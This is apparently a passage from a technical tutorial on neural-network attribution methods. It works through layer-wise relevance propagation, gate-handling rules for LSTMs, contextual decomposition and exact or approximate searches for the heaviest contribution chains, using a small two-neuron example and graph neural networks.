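Lu and colleagues found that a significant portion of the information flowed through skip connections rather than attention heads. They also reported that the patterns explained far more of BERT's performance than earlier methods based on attention or whole layers. BERT tended to do better where the patterns were more consistent across sentences.

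### How a greedy step can miss the best chain

Guided refinement is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never goes back. A small change to the two-neuron network is enough to make it fail. If B's connection to itself has weight 1.2 instead of 1, the heaviest chain from x_1 is B_1, B_2, B_3, with weight 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. All the ReLUs stay active. Refinement from the first timestep onwards compares these sums of chain weights:

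| Choice | Sum if we add A | Sum if we add B | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestep 1 | 1.85 | 0.09 | A_1 |
| Timestep 2, after A_1 | 1.5 | 0.35 | A_2 |
| Timestep 3, after A_1 and A_2 | 1 | 0.5 | A_3 |

The search ends with the chain A_1, A_2, A_3, whose weight is only 1. It discards B_1 immediately because the other three chains through B_1 have weights of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.25, which nearly cancel the heaviest chain's 1.44. If we chose the node at timestep 2 first, we would pick B_2, by 1.19 to 0.75, and the search would then find the heaviest chain. The result can therefore depend on the order we fill the gaps in.

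The search can miss the strongest chain even when no chains cancel. A node with a hundred chains of weight 0.02 has a sum of 2, so the search would choose it over a node with a single chain of weight 1. Du and colleagues therefore caution that the approximation used for BERT might not find the correct chains.

When every edge has one fixed weight, dynamic programming can find the exact heaviest chain, because the best way to continue from a node doesn't depend on how the chain got there. When chain scores are averaged along the integration line, the best continuation can depend on the earlier part of the chain. Suppose one ending has weight 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, and another has weight 0 on the first half and 0.9 on the second. The first ending has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. But if the beginning of the chain has weight 0 on the first half and 1 on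 the second, the whole chain scores 0 with the first ending and 0.45 with the other.

Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using only derivatives at the actual input, which allowed an exact search. In a six-layer BERT, they found that the heaviest chain from the subject ran mostly through skip connections in the earlier layers but through attention in the last layer. The importance of skip connections in BERT therefore doesn't seem to be just a product of the greedy search.

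## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing shares backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's value, rather than derivatives, back through the network. Each neuron receives a share of the output, called its relevance, and divides it among the neurons and inputs that feed it, according to how much each contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015, and others later extended it to recurrent networks and transformers.

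### Dividing an output of 7

In the two-neuron network, the output is A_3 + B_3 = 1 + 6, so A_3 starts with a relevance of 1 and B_3 with 6. To pass these back, we write out the sum that each neuron computed:

A_3 = A_2 − 0.5 B_2 + x_3 = 2 − 2 + 1 = 1

B_3 = 0.5 A_2 + B_2 + x_3 = 1 + 4 + 1 = 6

A_3 passes back +2, −2 and +1. Two of these amounts are twice as large as the relevance A_3 had to divide, because the contributions of A_2 and B_2 cancelled on the way forward. Adding up what each neuron receives and repeating the step gives:

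| Neuron | Relevance | Passed to A, one step earlier | Passed to B, one step earlier | Passed to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B_3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A_2 | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B_2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A_1 | 3.5 | | | 3.5 |
| B_1 | −0.5 | | | −0.5 |

The inputs end with 3, 2 and 2, the same scores as gradient-times-input.

The general formula is the epsilon rule. If a_j is the value of neuron or input j, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and z_k is the total that k receives before its activation function, then

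R_j = sum, over all neurons k that j feeds, of a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The stabiliser ε is a small positive number that keeps the denominator away from zero. With ε = 0 and no biases, every neuron passes on exactly what it received, so the input scores add up to the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) compares this to the conservation of electric charge in a circuit. In a recurrent network, the total has to include the scores of inputs that the backward pass has already reached. The neurons at timestep 2 hold 3 + 2 = 5, and x_3 has the other 2.

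Conservation fixes only the total of the relevance scores. In the two-neuron network, LRP gives the same scores as gradient-times-input for sequences of any length, so an early input's score can still vanish or explode while the other inputs' scores offset the change and keep the total fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) nevertheless presents conservation as an advantage over gradients, which may shrink or explode with depth.

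### The same chains with different weights

LRP also sums relevance over chains. Along the chain x_1, A_1, A_2, A_3, the input supplies 2/2 of A_1, A_1 supplies 2/2 of A_2, A_2 supplies 2/1 of A_3, and A_3 supplies 1/7 of the output. Multiplying these shares by the output, 7, gives the chain a relevance of 2, which equals the chain's weight, 1, times the input's value, 2.

The neuron values drop out because each appears once above and once below the line. *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (2021) uses the same cancellation for paths through graph networks. With an activation function f, the cancellation is incomplete. A neuron sends f(z) forward, but divides its relevance according to the total z. Each neuron on the chain therefore leaves behind a factor f(z)/z:

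relevance of a chain = x · w_1 · f(z_1)/z_1 · w_2 · f(z_2)/z_2 · …

Gradient-times-input uses the same formula but with the slope f′(z) in place of f(z)/z. Ancona and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that summing the modified chains gives exactly the scores of the epsilon rule if ε is negligible. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP rules more generally as a chain rule in which a modified term replaces each partial derivative.

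One backward pass is therefore enough here too, but it hides as much cancellation between chains as before. In the example, the relevances of all 14 chains add up to 7, while their absolute values add up to 14.

### When f(z)/z equals the slope

On a graph of f, the slope f′(z) belongs to the tangent at z, while f(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point. To see when they agree, we differentiate the ratio:

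d/dz [f(z)/z] = (z f′(z) − f(z)) / z²

If f′(z) = f(z)/z for every positive z, then the derivative of f(z)/z is zero, so the ratio is constant and f(z) = cz. The same holds for negative z, possibly with a different constant. The two methods therefore agree for all inputs only if f is a straight line through the origin, possibly with a bend at zero. ReLU is such a function, with c = 1 for positive z and c = 0 for negative z.

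For other functions, the difference can be large. For the tanh neuron from the first section, f(z)/z is 0.48, about seven times the slope, so LRP gives the input the neuron's full output of 0.96, while using the slope would give it 0.14.

For a function with f(0) = 0, such as tanh, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. LRP therefore multiplies average slopes along each chain, a shortcut that can give the wrong chain weights for integrated gradients. The inputs' shares still add up to the output, but they can differ from those of integrated gradients. Suppose h = tanh(3x_1), y = tanh(h + x_2) and both inputs are 1. LRP divides the output of 0.96 almost evenly, giving each input 0.48. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0.62 to x_1 and 0.34 to x_2, because h rises early on the integration line, while the output neuron's slope is still steep.

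The logistic function, which most gates use, outputs 0.5 when its total input z is zero, so f(z)/z grows without bound in magnitude as z approaches zero. At z = 0.1 the ratio is 5.25, while the slope is only 0.25. A neuron whose total of 0.1 came from contributions of 2 and −1.9 would pass back 20 and −19 times its own relevance. Ancona and colleagues found that in networks with logistic or softplus activations, LRP scores concentrated on a few inputs and were no longer meaningful.

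LRP also fails in some flat regions. In the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the first example for integrated gradients, the ReLU is off at x = 2, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to x.

### What biases and the stabiliser absorb

The epsilon rule treats a bias as a neuron with a constant value of 1. It receives a share of the relevance like any other neuron, but keeps it because it has no inputs to pass it back to. In the example with a bias of 1 on neuron A, the biases keep 4.25 of the output of 11.25, and the input scores don't change. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest testing an implementation by setting all biases to zero and checking that the input scores add up to the output.

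*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) describes an optional rule, off by default, that divides each bias equally among the neurons and inputs feeding the same neuron. The scores then add up to the output again, but the equal division is arbitrary. In the example with biases, it raises the score of x_1 from 3 to 6.23 (if the empty starting state receives nothing), although removing x_1 still lowers the output by exactly 3.

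The stabiliser also absorbs relevance, mostly where a neuron's total is small. Setting ε to 0.1 for the neurons of the bias-free example makes A_3, which has a total of 1, lose 9% of its relevance, while B_3, which has a total of 6, loses under 2%. The inputs then receive 2.75, 1.85 and 1.89, which sum to 6.49 instead of 7. With ε = 0.001, the value used in the 2017 paper, the loss would be only about 0.006.

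In a recurrent network, this loss repeats at every timestep. With ε = 0.1, a neuron that holds the value 1 for 20 timesteps would pass back only 15% of its relevance. Some researchers choose a large ε on purpose. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 in a feedforward model of a chaotic weather-like system to damp relevance through neurons with small totals and make the scores smoother.

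### Counting only positive contributions

Other rules prevent shares from exceeding the whole. The α1β0 rule, common in image recognition, ignores negative contributions and divides a neuron's relevance among the positive ones:

R_j = sum over k of (a_j w_jk)⁺ / (sum over i of (a_i w_ik)⁺) · R_k

where (v)⁺ is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. A_3 now divides its relevance of 1 between A_2 and x_3, two thirds to one third, and B_2 gets nothing from it. The inputs end with 4.11, 1.56 and 1.33. These still sum to 7, but the score of x_1 is now 37% higher than its measured effect of 3.

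The rule removes every chain that crosses from B to A, leaving four of the eight chains from x_1, and raises the shares of the remaining chains to compensate. This makes the calculation stable, but the user can no longer tell that B inhibits A.

The γ rule is a compromise that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. With γ = 1, A_3 passes back 1, −0.5 and 0.5 instead of 2, −2 and 1. For text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* recommends the epsilon rule with a small ε, which keeps the signs.

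### Relevance at a gate

A gate multiplies a signal s by a gate value g. The product s × g has no obvious division into contributions, because setting either factor to zero makes the whole product zero. Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed giving all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the gate already affected the forward pass by setting the size of the product, and therefore how much relevance the product can receive from the neurons above.

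In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed splitting the relevance equally between the signal and the gate. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) also describes rules that divide it in proportion to the totals entering each. These totals can nearly cancel if they have opposite signs. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* needed a stabiliser of 0.2 instead of 0.001 for the version with signed totals.

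Both of the simpler rules fit into the chain formula:

| Step along a chain | Gradient | LRP, all to the signal | LRP, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a weight w | w | w | w |
| Through an activation function | f′(z) | f(z)/z | f(z)/z |
| Through s × g, from the signal | g | g | g/2 |
| Through s × g, from the gate | s | 0 | s/2 |

In the earlier example, multiplying a signal of 10 by gates of 0.5 and 0.8 gives 4. The first rule assigns 4 to the signal and 0 to both gates. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the baseline keeps the gates at their actual values. The equal split depends on the order of multiplication. If the signal is multiplied by the 0.5 gate first, the 0.8 gate gets 2, and the signal and the 0.5 gate get 1 each.

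An LSTM multiplies a stored value by one forget gate per timestep. If relevance is split equally at each multiplication, the latest gate gets half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. After ten gates, less than 0.1% of the output's relevance is left for the stored value. The equal split also sends relevance into logistic neurons, where f(z)/z can be very large.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* derives the first rule from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point. The product of a logistic gate and a tanh signal is zero only where the signal is zero, so expanding around the nearest such point changes only the signal, and the gate's term vanishes. The signal's term is inexact because tanh is curved. For a signal total of 2, the term is the gate's value times 2, while the actual product is the gate's value times 0.96. The term would be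 exact with ReLU or no activation function on the signal. The expansion point serves as a baseline where the signal is absent and the gate is already set.

### The chains that the first rule deletes

Giving a gate no relevance removes every chain that enters a gate. Only one of the four routes from an LSTM layer's input to its hidden state remains, the one through the candidate and the cell state. In the two-layer language model that Lu and colleagues studied, this leaves 1 of the 16 gate-level chains when the verb directly follows the subject, 32 of 6,946 when three words separate them, and 80 of 41,561 when four do. The remaining chains always include the primary chain.

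Relevance is still conserved because the signal receives the share that would have gone to the gate. Conservation can also be shown by freezing every gate and every ratio f(z)/z at its current value. The network then becomes a linear function of its inputs, apart from biases, and the gradient-times-input scores of a linear function add up to its output.

The surviving chains still contain the gates' values. A memory cell that adds 2, 1 and 1 over three timesteps, with a forget gate of 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third, ends with 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 1 = 2.6, and the rule gives the three additions 0.8, 0.8 and 1. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* observes that the product of forget gates makes relevance fall exponentially with distance, unless the gates stay near 1. This is reasonable as an account of what remains in the cell, since the first addition has shrunk from 2 to 0.8.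 Splitting relevance equally between gate and signal would give the three additions 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and the two forget gates 0.2 and 0.8.

But the rule can give a score of 0 to an input that the output depends on. Suppose x_1 stores a value of 10, and x_2 only opens the gate that lets it out. The output is 10, and without x_2 it would be 0, yet the rule gives x_1 a score of 10 and x_2 a score of 0. If the stored value came from a bias instead, no input would get any relevance. The rule would also pass no relevance through the connections by which unit 1150, in the agreement network, helps to keep the forget gates open between subject and verb.

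Words that modify other words can still receive relevance. Arras, Osman and colleagues averaged LRP scores from a sentiment classifier over 213 two-word phrases like "not good". For the negative prediction, "not" scored 2.5 and "good" scored −1.4. In phrases like "very good", the intensifier scored 1.1 and the adjective 4.5. A word that acted only on gates would have scored zero, so the classifier evidently stores something for "not" in its signals as well. The size of that contribution can depend on the context through the gates.

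Another option is to change the network. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* proposes an LSTM whose forget gates are fixed at 1 and whose candidates are always positive, so that contributions to the cell can't cancel. The current input enters only through the candidate, and the other gates see only the previous hidden state. But the gates can still respond to earlier inputs, and LRP assigns no relevance to that influence. A version without gates avoids this problem but loses selective memory.

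### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduces contextual decomposition, which splits the gates into parts instead of ignoring them. The method starts from a chosen word or phrase and runs forward. At every timestep, it divides the hidden state and the cell state into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves anything else. The phrase's score is the effect of the final β on the output.

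The method splits an activation function's output among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. Suppose a tanh neuron receives 2 from the phrase and −1 from the rest, and so outputs tanh(1) = 0.76. If the phrase comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 0.96, and if it comes second, from −0.76 to 0.76. The average increase is 1.24, which leaves −0.48 for the rest. LRP would split the output in proportion to the inputs, giving 1.52 to the phrase and −0.76 to the rest.

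Multiplying two such sums then produces cross-terms. If a gate of 0.8 gets 0.5 from the phrase and 0.3 from the rest, and a signal of 1 gets 0.6 from the phrase and 0.4 from the rest, then the phrase gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the product. The remaining 0.5 goes to γ, including 0.38 from terms that mix the phrase with the rest. A phrase term multiplied by a bias counts toward the phrase. LRP that assigns all relevance to the signal would give the phrase 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

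Contextual decomposition keeps some chains through the input and forget gates. It leaves the output gate whole, because splitting it brought no improvement, and multiplies both parts of the cell state by that gate, as LRP's first rule does.

For any one phrase, β and γ add up to the whole output. Scores computed separately for each word may not, because each computation assigns every mixed term to γ. Separating β from γ is still useful. In a restaurant review containing "used to be my favorite", the method rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four other methods that Murdoch and colleagues tested rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

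This method needs one forward run per phrase. Scoring all T words therefore takes about T² timesteps, compared with 2T for LRP, and scoring every possible phrase in a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs. Arras, Osman and colleagues suspect that the division of activation functions becomes inaccurate when gates saturate.

### Adding up the updates to the hidden state

A cheaper scheme uses the fact that gated networks mostly keep their old state and add something to it. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, write the update as

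h_t = α_t · h_(t−1) + update_t

where α_t is the fraction of the old state that survives. Their method, REAT, credits word t with its update, multiplied by all later values of α and by the output weights. For the memory cell above, this gives 0.8, 0.8 and 1, the same as LRP. Simply taking the change in the state at each timestep would give 2, 0 and 0.6, because the second word's addition exactly offsets what the cell forgets at that step.

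A GRU follows this equation exactly, with its update gate as α_t. For an LSTM, REAT uses an approximation, α_t = f_t · o_t / o_(t−1), which treats the hidden state as the cell state times the output gate and ignores the tanh between them. The ratio can exceed 1 if the output gate was nearly closed one step earlier. The scores add up to the output for any values of α, because the intermediate states cancel in the sum, so completeness can't be used to test whether the approximation is good.

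REAT keeps only the direct connection from each state to the next. If an earlier word influences the candidate at timestep t, REAT credits word t, whereas LRP would trace the influence further back. REAT scores a phrase by summing its words' scores, so it can't separate how the words interact. However, it usually needs only one forward run. For a 20-word sentence, that is 20 timesteps of computation, compared with about 40 for LRP and 400 for contextual decomposition.

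### LRP in large models

Ancona and colleagues once noted that special rules for gates would prevent the use of ordinary backpropagation and require custom code. Later work removed this obstacle. Arras, Puri and colleagues show how to obtain LRP as gradient-times-input after rewriting a few operations. Quantities in square brackets count as constants during the backward pass:

| Operation | Rewritten as |
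|---|---|
| f(z) | z · [f(z)/z] |
| s × g, all to the signal | s × [g] |
| s × g, equal split | ½ s g + [½ s g] |

The rewritten operations have the same values as the originals but different derivatives, which are listed in the earlier table of steps. Computing one LRP variant this way was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as using an existing toolbox on a BERT model, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

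In a transformer, attention weights multiply the vectors that move between words, much as gates multiply signals. Treating the attention weights as constants gives all the relevance to the vectors, which play the role of the signal, and misses whatever determined where the model attended. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, splits the relevance equally between the vectors and the attention weights. It then needs a rule for softmax, which produces those weights. Softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its relevance behaves like that of a bias, and the rule doesn't conserve the total.

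*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies these modified gradients to forecasting models, with one backward pass per prediction. *RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary gradients in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients to find which components of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes RelP as gradient-times-input with a modified backward pass.

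In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study mistakes by Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on standard benchmarks. They explained the difference in score between the wrong token and a better alternative. Inputs from GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, averaged more than 12,000 tokens. The attributions were informative for some failures but not for others.

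Tan and colleagues also wanted to know how relevance moved between the hidden states of neighbouring layers. One backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but not how much of it each state passed to each state in the layer below. In the two-neuron network, we can calculate this easily because each connection is a single weight. In a transformer, a whole layer of computation lies between the two hidden states, so they had to propagate the relevance of each state separately. They processed many states together in batches, and left out states and connections with little relevance to keep the graph manageable.

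## Summing chosen chains and finding the heaviest ones

A backward pass gives one total per input or neuron, while listing every chain is practical only for short sequences or coarse nodes. With small changes to the backward pass, we can add up only the chains that stay within a chosen group of neurons, or find the few heaviest chains without listing the others. Researchers developed several of these methods for graph neural networks, which unroll much like recurrent networks.

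### Chains through a graph

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule whose atoms are the nodes and whose bonds are the edges. Each node has a vector. Each layer sums each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and uses a small neural network to turn the sum into the node's new vector. After three layers of this message passing, a node's vector can depend on nodes up to three edges away.

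Unrolling produces one copy of the graph for each layer. An atom's copy in layer 3 receives signals from the layer-2 copies of itself and its neighbours, just as a neuron's copy at timestep 3 receives signals from timestep 2. Every layer uses the same graph connections, as every timestep uses the same matrix W, but the small networks usually have different weights in each layer.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, score each chain through this unrolled graph separately. They argue that a score per node doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or because of its connections. Their method works backwards along one chain at a time. It first attributes the output to the chain's last connection. That connection's score depends on the vectors one layer down, so the method can attribute the score to the connection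 before it, and so on back to the input.

With gradient-times-input at every step, the chain scores add up to the output in a bias-free ReLU network. Schnake and colleagues prefer LRP at every step, because gradients in deep networks are noisy and biases would otherwise absorb part of the output. They call this version GNN-LRP.

The scores come from a Taylor expansion in the graph's connections. The terms of that expansion record which connections a chain uses, but not their order. In the two-neuron network, the chains A_1, B_2, A_3 and B_1, A_2, B_3 each use the A-to-B and B-to-A connections once. The expansion would merge their contributions for x_1, −0.5 each, into a single −1. Scoring the chains separately also shows when the signal crossed in each direction.

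A node in these networks holds many neurons, so a chain of nodes contains many neuron-level chains. One of the small networks in the experiments below has 1, 20, 20 and 2 neurons per node in successive layers, so each node-level chain contains 1 × 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 neuron-level chains.

### Adding up the chains within a group

Chemists often want a score for a group of atoms rather than for a single chain. We can score a group S by adding up the scores of all the chains that stay inside it, but the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute this sum in one backward pass.

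The derivation uses the distributive law again. Let i, j and k be neurons at timesteps 1, 2 and 3 of a recurrent network, w the local derivatives between them, and v_k the derivative of the output with respect to k. Then, over all chains inside S:

sum over i, j, k in S of w_ij · w_jk · v_k = sum over i in S of [ sum over j in S of w_ij · ( sum over k in S of w_jk · v_k ) ]

We can work out the innermost sum once for each j and reuse it for every i. In general, with b_t(j) for the total weight of all permitted endings from neuron j at timestep t:

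b_t(j) = sum, over all i in S, of (local derivative from j to i) · b_(t+1)(i)

This pass differs from the ordinary backward pass only in summing over the neurons in the group S instead of all neurons. Each step takes about |S|² multiplications, where |S| is the group's size, so the total for L layers falls from the order of |S|^L to L·|S|². For a group of ten neurons over ten timesteps, the pass covers 10^10 chains using 900 recurrent connections.

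In the running example, if S contains only neuron A, the pass gives 1 at each of A_3, A_2 and A_1. Multiplying by the input's value of 2 gives a contribution of 2. Neuron B alone also gives 2. These contributions add up to 4, while x_1's score is 3, because the six chains that cross between A and B sum to −1.

Xiong and colleagues use such differences to measure how parts of a molecule act together. The joint effect of two parts is their score together minus the score of each alone, here 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. They applied this measure to a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. In one molecule, a nitro group (NO₂) combined with the neighbouring carbon ring was a strong indicator that it does, which agrees with laboratory studies. Scores for single atoms could not show this joint effect.

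The group S can also change between timesteps. If S contains both neurons at timesteps 1 and 3 but only A at timestep 2, the pass gives 0.75, the total weight of x_1's chains through A_2. The pass gives the weight of a single chain when S contains one neuron per timestep, and it is the ordinary backward pass when S contains every neuron. Xiong and colleagues derive standard LRP and GNN-LRP from the same formula.

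To run the pass with standard software, we replace each hidden value h_j outside S with [h_j], where the brackets again mark a value held constant during the backward pass. The network's output stays the same, but no gradient flows through the neurons outside S.

Xiong and colleagues timed both approaches on artificial graphs of 25 nodes, with groups of five:

| Layers | Possible node-level chains in the group | Chain by chain | Restricted pass |
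|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 625 | 224 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 5 | 15,625 | 6,070 ms | 6.4 ms |
| 7 | 390,625 | 142,000 ms | 9.8 ms |

Adding two layers multiplies the number of possible chains by 25, and the measured time for the chain-by-chain version rose by factors of 27 and 23. The restricted pass took only a few milliseconds longer each time.

The same method could help measure how much of the subject's influence in the agreement network stays in the two cells that carry grammatical number, which a list of gate-level chains could not show. A restricted pass could add up every chain that stays in those cells once it reaches the second layer, for a gap of any length. The group would have to include both the cell state and the hidden state of each cell.

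### Chains that leave the group

A restricted sum ignores a chain completely if it leaves the group even once. Xiong and colleagues want an important group to meet two conditions. The network should give almost the same output with the group alone, and a very different output without it. The restricted sum reflects only how the group performs alone, so they add a discount:

score of S = sum, over all chains that visit S at least once, of α^(number of visits outside S) · contribution of the chain

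Here α is a number between 0 and 1. For neuron A and the first input, the eight chains give:

| Visits to B | Chains | Contribution | Discounted, with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left out |

The score is 1.625. With α = 0 it would be 2, the restricted sum. With α = 1 it would be 1, which is x_1's total of 3 minus the chain that stays in B.

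This also takes only two backward passes. The first multiplies by α at every neuron outside S and gives 1.875. That total includes the chain that never visits A, weighted by 0.5³. We compute that chain's discounted contribution, 0.25, with a second pass restricted to B and subtract it.

We can test both conditions by silencing a neuron throughout the sequence. If we silence B, neuron A takes the values 2, 3 and 4, and the output is 4, which equals A's restricted sum over all three inputs, 2 + 1 + 1. If we silence A instead, the output falls from 7 to 4, and this drop of 3 equals A's score for all inputs with α = 1.

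The agreement is exact because every ReLU stays active. With inputs 2, 0 and 0, neuron A is off at the last step because B inhibits it, so A's restricted sum is 0. But if we silence B, A stays at 2 and the output is also 2. The restricted sum therefore describes the chains that are active in the full network, and may not predict what the group would output if the other neurons were silenced.

The best value of α depended on the task. In the artificial graphs, where five of the 25 nodes determine the right answer and the others are random, values near 0 worked best for finding those five. For a set of molecules and a set of sentences, no one knew the right explanation, so the researchers tested the scores by adding or removing nodes in order and recording how the network's output changed.

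Setting α above 0 sometimes gave a better order. When each method used its best α, their method won six of eight comparisons with three simpler methods. They had no procedure for choosing α in advance, so this result is somewhat optimistic.

### Replacing the sum with a maximum

To compute a restricted sum, we first have to choose a group of neurons. With 650 neurons there are 2^650 possible groups, so we may prefer to search for the heaviest chain directly. The backward pass can do this if we store the weight of each neuron's heaviest ending instead of the sum over all its endings.

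The greedy pattern search failed on a version of the two-neuron network in which B's connection to itself had weight 1.2. Ignoring minus signs for now, the maximum pass on that network goes as follows:

| From | Via A, one step later | Via B, one step later | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1, via A_3 |
| B_2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2, via B_3 |
| A_1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 1, via A_2 |
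| B_1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | 1.44, via B_2 |

The highest value at timestep 1 is 1.44, at B_1. Following the stored choices forward from there gives the chain B_1, B_2, B_3, which the greedy search missed because it compared net sums.

Du and colleagues generalize this to any pair of operations that forms a semiring, and the backward pass stays equally fast. A semiring mainly requires that one operation distributes over the other and that both have neutral elements, like 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication.

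The distributive law for maxima, a · max(b, c) = max(ab, ac), holds only if the weight a isn't negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. Suppose a neuron has two possible endings, with weights 1 and −3, and a connection of weight −2 leads into it. The complete chains have weights −2 and 6. A pass that keeps only the larger ending, 1, misses the chain of weight 6. Such chains occur whenever one neuron inhibits another that is itself inhibitory.

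In their main text, Du and colleagues define the maximum version over all real numbers, where the law fails. Their appendix fixes this by storing two values at each node, one for the most positive ending and one for the most negative. The two swap roles when the pass crosses a negative connection. In the original example, A_2 stores 1 and 0.5, and B_2 stores 1 and −0.5. When the pass reaches the first timestep, the most positive chain weight is 1 and the most negative is −0.5, which matches the table of eight chains.

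### The K heaviest chains

Even the heaviest chain may be a small part of the total. In the original example, the heaviest chain for x_1 has 22% of the summed absolute weight. For an input that crosses ten timesteps, the heaviest chain still has weight 1, but that is 1.3% of the sum. Reaching half the sum takes the 168 heaviest of the 1,024 chains.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, find as many of the heaviest chains as we ask for. They deal with the signs by searching for the largest absolute weights and checking the sign of each chain afterwards. After finding the heaviest chain, they split all the others into sets according to where they first differ from it. In the network with the weight of 1.2, the heaviest chain is B_1, B_2, B_3, which leaves three sets:

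| Chains that | Heaviest member | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| don't start at B_1 | A_1, A_2, A_3 | 1 |
| start at B_1 but don't continue to B_2 | B_1, A_2, A_3 | −0.5 |
| start with B_1, B_2 but don't end at B_3 | B_1, B_2, A_3 | −0.6 |

Every remaining chain belongs to exactly one of these sets, so the second heaviest chain is the heaviest member of one of them. That chain is A_1, A_2, A_3. To find the third, we split that chain's set in the same way and compare the heaviest members of all the sets again. Two chains now tie with a magnitude of 0.6, one positive and one negative.

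Each split requires a new choice at only one timestep, after which the search can follow the choices it stored in the maximum pass. With H neurons per timestep and L timesteps, finding the first chain takes on the order of L·H² operations, and each further chain takes at most on the order of L²·H. For 650 neurons and ten timesteps, that is roughly four million operations for the first chain and at most about 65,000 for each of the others.

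The results are exact, which Xiong and colleagues confirmed by listing all the neuron-level chains for two small graphs. Their search found the 100 heaviest chains in 3.4 seconds, while the full listing took more than three hours.

These lists also show that the single heaviest chain may mean little. In one graph, the top 54 chains had scores between 0.12953489 and 0.12953492. They went through the same neurons in the two middle layers but differed in the graph nodes they visited. In the other graph, the top 64 chains were all negative, so finding even one positive chain would have required retrieving the top 65.

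The search ranks chains by absolute weight, so it is guaranteed to find the heaviest positive chains only if it continues until the list includes as many positive chains as we want. On ten molecules, more than half of the heaviest chains were positive when the researchers used LRP's γ rule, which strengthens positive weights, with γ of at least 0.2. Finding K positive chains then takes a list of fewer than 2K chains. With ordinary gradients in a network with many inhibitory connections, the list could be much longer.

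### Heaviest chain or heaviest group

Often we want the heaviest chain of nodes, or of gates, rather than of neurons. The score of such a chain is a sum over neuron-level chains. The maximum pass no longer works, because the best ending from a node can depend on which of the node's neurons the beginning reaches. Weights averaged along an integration line cause a similar difficulty.

Suppose a node contains neurons p and q. One ending has weight 3 from p and 0 from q, and another has weight 1 from each. The first ending's weights sum to 3 and the second's to 2. But if the beginning of the chain reaches only q, the first ending contributes nothing and the second contributes 1.

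Xiong and colleagues accept this risk. Their approximate search compares the endings' sums over neurons and keeps the best ending for each node. After each choice, it carries the correct values for the individual neurons to the next step. The score of any chain it finds is therefore correct, but it may miss a better chain.

The comparison is reliable if all of a node's neurons pass relevance back in similar proportions. In four datasets, the average cosine similarity between one neuron's proportions and the node's average was above 0.8, where 1 means identical proportions. The approximate search keeps the signs, because adding absolute values would change the sums too much. Keeping the signs is a second possible source of error, because the maximum pass is unreliable for negative values. Most non-zero sums were positive, but in the artificial graphs about a third were negative.

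To measure the approximate search's accuracy, the researchers compared its results with full lists of chains for ten correctly classified graphs from each of the four datasets. Their curves show good agreement for γ of at least 0.2 but poor agreement for γ = 0, where the method is equivalent to gradient-times-input in a ReLU network without biases. The good results at higher γ therefore don't show that the search would work on ordinary gradients.

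A larger test used a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. At the start, 2% of them were infected, and at each of four steps every infected person had a 0.6 probability of infecting each contact. The graph network predicted who would be infected at the end with 82.5% accuracy, close to the 83.1% possible for someone who knew the simulation's rules. The five heaviest chains found by the approximate search had a recall of 94.2% for the true infection chain.

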